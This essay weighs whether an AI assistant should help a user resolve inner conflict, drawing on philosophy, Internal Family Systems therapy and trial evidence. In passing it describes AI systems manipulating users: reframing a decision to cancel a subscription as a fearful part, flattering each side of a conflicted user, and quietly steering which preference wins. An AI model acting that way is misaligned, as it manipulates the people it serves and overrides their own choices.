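Inner conflict wastes effort. Ana puts effort into setting blocks and more into undoing them, and some nights she gets neither sleep nor much enjoyment. Conflicts can also grow because, as *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* explains, the planning part of a mind can't see directly what a protective part is trying to prevent. New protectors can pile up before the planning part finds a strategy that avoids every harm. Force can make the conflict worse, because someone who bullies herself into working may come to flinch from work she would have enjoyed.

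An integrated person is also easier to serve well. If Ana's parts agreed, the assistant would do the same thing whether it followed her decisions, served each part or modelled her as a whole. But this convenience mostly benefits the assistant and its developer, and it gives an assistant trained on approval a reason to make people simpler.

People ask for this help. Brownstone, Hunsicker and Greene (2024), in *Internal Family Systems*, counted 45,764 therapists on one American directory who mentioned using IFS. A patient called Noah told McAllen that thinking in parts made it easier to listen to his own concerns. This demand shows that people want relief and want to understand themselves, but it doesn't show that they want any part of themselves to disappear.

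The philosopher Christine Korsgaard makes a more basic argument in *Self-Constitution* (2009), that a movement is Ana's action only if it comes from Ana as a whole, and not just from something inside her, as a sneeze does. If reason and desire fight and the stronger one moves the body, the person has no role. Korsgaard prefers a model she finds in Plato, in which appetite makes proposals, reason decides and spirit carries out the decision, much as a city acts through its constitution. For Korsgaard, acting means unifying oneself under a principle that holds for more than a moment. If Ana's decision at six lapses as soon as she feels like doing something else, it was hardly a decision, and whichever desire is strongest at the time controls her body. Korsgaard allows people to revise a principle for a good reason, but Ana seems to have none, because all she learns between six and 11.30 is how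 her evening went.

If Korsgaard is right, an assistant that helps Ana unify herself isn't imposing an aim on her, because she has to pursue unity whenever she acts. But Korsgaard's argument supports less help than it seems to. Ana could unify herself either by continuing to set the block or by giving it up. She doesn't need to merge her wants, since she could settle on a principle and still want to watch the videos. She also has to do the unifying herself, because if the assistant quietly removed one side of the conflict, she would be calmer without having decided anything.

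### The case against

Some conflicts are reasonable. A woman whose father is dying in pain may want his life both to end soon and to last, and each want reflects something true about her situation. If a helper relieved her of either, she would understand her situation less well. Ana's conflict is much milder, but she too has reason to want both sleep and an hour to herself. If her friend is right, the conflict is also the best evidence that her days are too full.

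Merging can silence a part without anyone noticing. Ana's requests at 11.30 might stop because she found another time for videos, or because she became too ashamed to ask. We might not learn which from her own account, because her verbal self could give a fluent explanation in either case.

Some people also value having several selves, and they could reasonably take an unrequested offer to merge them as a threat. An assistant that equated unity with health would be taking a side in their lives without being asked.

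Perhaps the most serious objection is that the helper may decide which part wins. A therapist or an assistant chooses what to ask about, when to ask, and which answers to follow up, and therapists' procedures show how much depends on those choices.

### How therapists do it

Ally, Veltz and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems*, divide IFS into two phases, called unblending and unburdening. Together with what McAllen saw and a therapist's description in Counselling Directory's *Internal family systems therapy (IFS)*, their account gives roughly this sequence:

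1. The client picks any passing thought, feeling or sensation as a "trail head" and notices where she feels it in her body.
2. The therapist asks how she feels towards it. If she hates it, the therapist treats the hatred as another part and asks about that. They continue until she feels curious or compassionate, which IFS therapists take as a sign that she is speaking from the "Self", a core consciousness that they don't count as a part.
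3. She asks a protective part what it fears would happen if it stopped doing its job.
4. Once she has a steady relationship with her parts, she returns in imagination to the painful memory that a wounded part carries, and lets go of what she came to believe because of it.
5. She goes back to the protective part, which may choose an easier role, and checks in with it between sessions.

This is mostly cooperation, since the parts survive with new roles, although the protective part has to change. But the therapist presumes that someone who speaks angrily is speaking from a part, and may take someone who speaks gently to be speaking as the whole person. So if Ana sounds calmer at six than at 11.30, her wish for sleep has an advantage before anyone has examined it.

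McAllen experienced the third step herself. She told Richard Schwartz, who founded IFS, that she was sceptical of it. He asked her to locate the scepticism in her body and ask it what it was afraid would happen if it were less sceptical. She struggled to focus and got no answer. The question presupposes that her scepticism was a frightened protector, but it could have been a journalist's sound judgement about a therapy with little research behind it. An AI could use the same technique on a user who wants to cancel a subscription, and treat the decision as a part that needs reassurance.

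Sotala's *Integrating disagreeing subagents* (2019) draws on several therapies and suggests that many of them work by bringing conflicting beliefs into consciousness together, so that the brain can detect the contradiction. Later that year he summarised *Unlocking the Emotional Brain*, by Bruce Ecker, Robin Ticic and Laurel Hulley, which sets out one such method. The therapist helps the client put an emotional belief into words, find an experience that contradicts it, hold both in mind at once, and repeat this several times. Later they check whether the old reaction has returned.

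One of the book's clients, Richard, doubted himself whenever he wanted to speak in a meeting. He discovered that he expected confidence to make him as overbearing as his father. Then he saw a colleague confidently make a suggestion that Richard had kept to himself, and the others were pleased. After he had held his old expectation and the memory of that meeting in mind together several times, his self-doubt faded. Ecker and colleagues explain such changes by memory reconsolidation, in which recalling a memory briefly opens it to revision. Laboratory attempts to change people's fear memories in this way have had mixed results.

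With Ana, the assistant would have to choose which belief to contradict. It could contrast her mother's rule that staying up is shameful with a late night that did her no harm, or her feeling that the late hour is the only time she has to herself with a free Sunday afternoon. Either exercise might reduce her conflict. But the first would weaken her wish for the block and the second her wish for the videos, so the assistant's choice of exercise would largely decide which wish prevailed.

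### What the trials found

Most studies of IFS are small, and many have no comparison group. Hodgdon, Anderson and colleagues, whose team included Schwartz, gave 16 sessions to adults with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and histories of childhood trauma. Of the 13 who had PTSD and completed the treatment, only one still met the criteria for it at the end and a month later. In *A pilot study of an online group-based Internal Family Systems intervention*, Ally, Tobiasz-Veltz and colleagues (2025) offered 12 weekly groups and six individual sessions to ten people with PTSD and a substance use disorder, to test whether the programme was acceptable to patients and practical to run. Ally and colleagues (2026) enrolled 30 patients in a 16-week online programme called PARTS, and 24 of the 26 who started it finished. Their PTSD symptoms fell, especially in those who gained more self-compassion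 and distance from their thoughts, and nobody reported an adverse event. None of these three studies had a comparison group, so they can't show how many patients would have improved without the treatment.

In *A randomized controlled trial of an online group-based internal family systems treatment*, Joss, Comeau and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 60 patients with PTSD to either PARTS, the internal family systems treatment, or a nature-based stress-reduction programme. Both groups had 16 weekly group sessions and eight individual ones. PTSD symptoms fell significantly in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The PARTS patients attended more group sessions and were more satisfied. With 30 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a fairly large difference. Because everybody received a treatment, it also can't show how much of the improvement was due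 to either programme. According to IFS Institute's *New Research Milestone*, the institute's non-profit partner funded the trial, and an independent team carried it out.

An earlier trial randomly assigned 79 people with rheumatoid arthritis to an IFS programme or to education about their illness. The IFS group had somewhat less pain and better physical function afterward. The American Psychological Association told McAllen that it would need much more research before making a recommendation about using IFS for PTSD. The evidence has a further gap for Ana, because these trials measured symptoms, and a patient's nightmares could stop while her parts disagreed as much as ever.

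Researchers have studied merging mainly in dissociative identity disorder. The 2011 guidelines of the International Society for the Study of Trauma and Dissociation use "fusion" for the point at which identities stop feeling separate, and "integration" for the longer process that can include it. They describe complete fusion as the most stable outcome, but acknowledge that many patients can't achieve it or don't want it, and that a cooperative arrangement between identities may be more realistic for them. They also advise therapists not to favour some identities or try to get rid of others, which would be a good rule for an assistant too.

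The evidence that merging a patient's identities works better than getting the identities to cooperate is weak. Joan Ellason and Colin Ross (1997) reassessed 54 of 135 hospital patients after two years, and the 12 who had become integrated had improved more than the rest. But patients who were recovering anyway may have been more likely to integrate, and the other 81 weren't reassessed. Two later trials can't show which approach is better, because they tested programmes that prepare patients for this work by teaching safety and ways of coping. A Norwegian trial published in 2022 added 20 group sessions to the individual therapy of 59 patients with complex dissociative disorders, who did no better during the group treatment than with individual therapy alone. In a larger trial reported in 2025, patients using an online programme, Finding Solid Ground, improved more than those on a waiting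 list.

### Harms, and what a chatbot might add

Brownstone and colleagues warn that encouraging people to split themselves into parts could disorganise those who already struggle to tell what is real. They think therapists may be using IFS with psychotic patients, whom the existing studies excluded. They also report that former clients have sued IFS practitioners over false memories. IFS Institute's *Response to New York Magazine Article* lists allegations about Castlewood, an American treatment centre where Schwartz consulted and trained staff. They include bullying, sexualised behaviour and therapists imposing their own agendas. The institute says such conduct is contrary to IFS, and that IFS does not accept recovered memories as fact without corroboration. Institute for Creative Mindfulness' *Therapy is Not a Science*, by a longstanding critic who finds IFS too simple for dissociative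 disorders, still calls the New York Magazine article unfair.

Human therapists led the treatment in all the IFS studies above, so the results don't carry over to an app. The best-known trial of a generative AI therapist, published in 2025, tested Therabot with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Those who used it improved more over four weeks than those on a waiting list. But Therabot's developers based it on cognitive behavioural therapy, staff monitored its messages, and the trial didn't test whether it could mediate between parts.

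Chatbots also tend to agree with their users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the update made the model too flattering. A chatbot with this fault might tell Ana at six that the videos are a weakness, and at 11.30 that she deserves them. Each part of her would then have a better argument against the other.

### Measuring inner coherence

Kanwal and Tran propose that AI systems should respect a limit on a user's inner conflict, which they call inner coherence. At each time t, a number D records how far the layers of her preferences, such as urges, goals and values, disagree about what to do in her present situation. The system adds these up over the whole period:

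J = D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + …

Here γ is a number up to 1 that can give later conflict less weight. A system may adopt a way of behaving only if J stays below a chosen tolerance.

They leave D open and suggest several ways to calculate it. Suppose that at 11.30 Ana's urge alone would lift the block 90% of the time, and her long-term commitment alone would lift it 20% of the time. One suggestion, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with nothing in common. It gives about 0.40 for Ana. Another suggestion counts the pairs of options that the layers rank in opposite orders. Ana has only one pair, and the layers disagree about it, so this measure gives the maximum, and would do so even if she hardly cared.

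The divergence falls to zero if the commitment weakens until it would also lift the block 90% of the time, or if the urge weakens to 20%. A system that pursued only coherence would have no reason to prefer either change, and would probably make whichever was easier. The divergence also depends on the situation. If both layers are happy with videos at nine, the assistant can reduce her conflict by suggesting them, without changing either layer.

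Kanwal and Tran describe the tolerance as the amount of disagreement a system may induce, but J also includes conflict that Ana had before she installed the assistant. An assistant could therefore exceed the limit by leaving a deeply divided person alone. Two of their other constraints weigh against changing a person's preferences. One caps how far and how fast a system may shift them compared with a baseline, such as how they would have developed with minimal intervention. The other requires a system to keep a person's options open when her preferences conflict. Together they favour rearranging Ana's evening over working on her wants. Kanwal and Tran add that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where existing preferences reflect harm such as addiction, so the caps can't be the same for everyone.

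### When help could be legitimate

The assistant should help Ana integrate only if she asks for that, and so far she has only asked for a block. It could point out once that she has lifted the block on most nights this month and offer to help her look at why. If she replies on a Saturday that she is sick of arguing with herself, that counts as asking. "Make me stop wanting the videos", typed at six, is a weaker request, because one part of her is telling the assistant to remove another. The assistant should raise it with her again at 11.30 before acting on it.

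The assistant should then let Ana speak for each part in her own words. For two weeks it could ask her the same question at six and at 11.30: "What would you miss if you didn't get this tonight?" On the following Saturday it could show her all the answers side by side, unedited. The question is plain because asking what a want is afraid of would imply that something is wrong with it. The assistant can hear a part out without giving it a veto, just as it can take note of a scrupulous person's fear of sinning without helping her repeat a prayer all night.

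Next, the assistant should suggest the smallest change that might work, with an end date. For two weeks, Ana could watch videos at nine and have the app blocked from eleven, which would change her timetable without trying to change what she wants. If the requests at 11.30 stop, she may not need deeper help. If she watches at nine and still asks for the app at 11.30, her friend's view that she only needs an hour's rest becomes less plausible, and the assistant can ask Ana what she makes of that.

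Some changes are hard to reverse, and the assistant shouldn't attempt them on its own. Ana might want to revisit the childhood memories behind her mother's rule, but a helper's suggestions can create false memories in that kind of work. She should do it with a qualified therapist, if at all. The same goes for merging identities. Nora's assistant can carry messages between June and Kit, but it shouldn't encourage them to merge.

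The helper shouldn't have a stake in a particular outcome. A video app is a bad mediator between Ana and her videos, and a general assistant is only somewhat better if its developer rewards it for users' approval. The helper also shouldn't treat quiet nights as proof of success. A month later, it could show her what she wrote at six and at 11.30 during those two weeks and ask whether she has lost anything she cared about. If she has, she should be able to return to the old arrangement, even if that means arguing with herself again.
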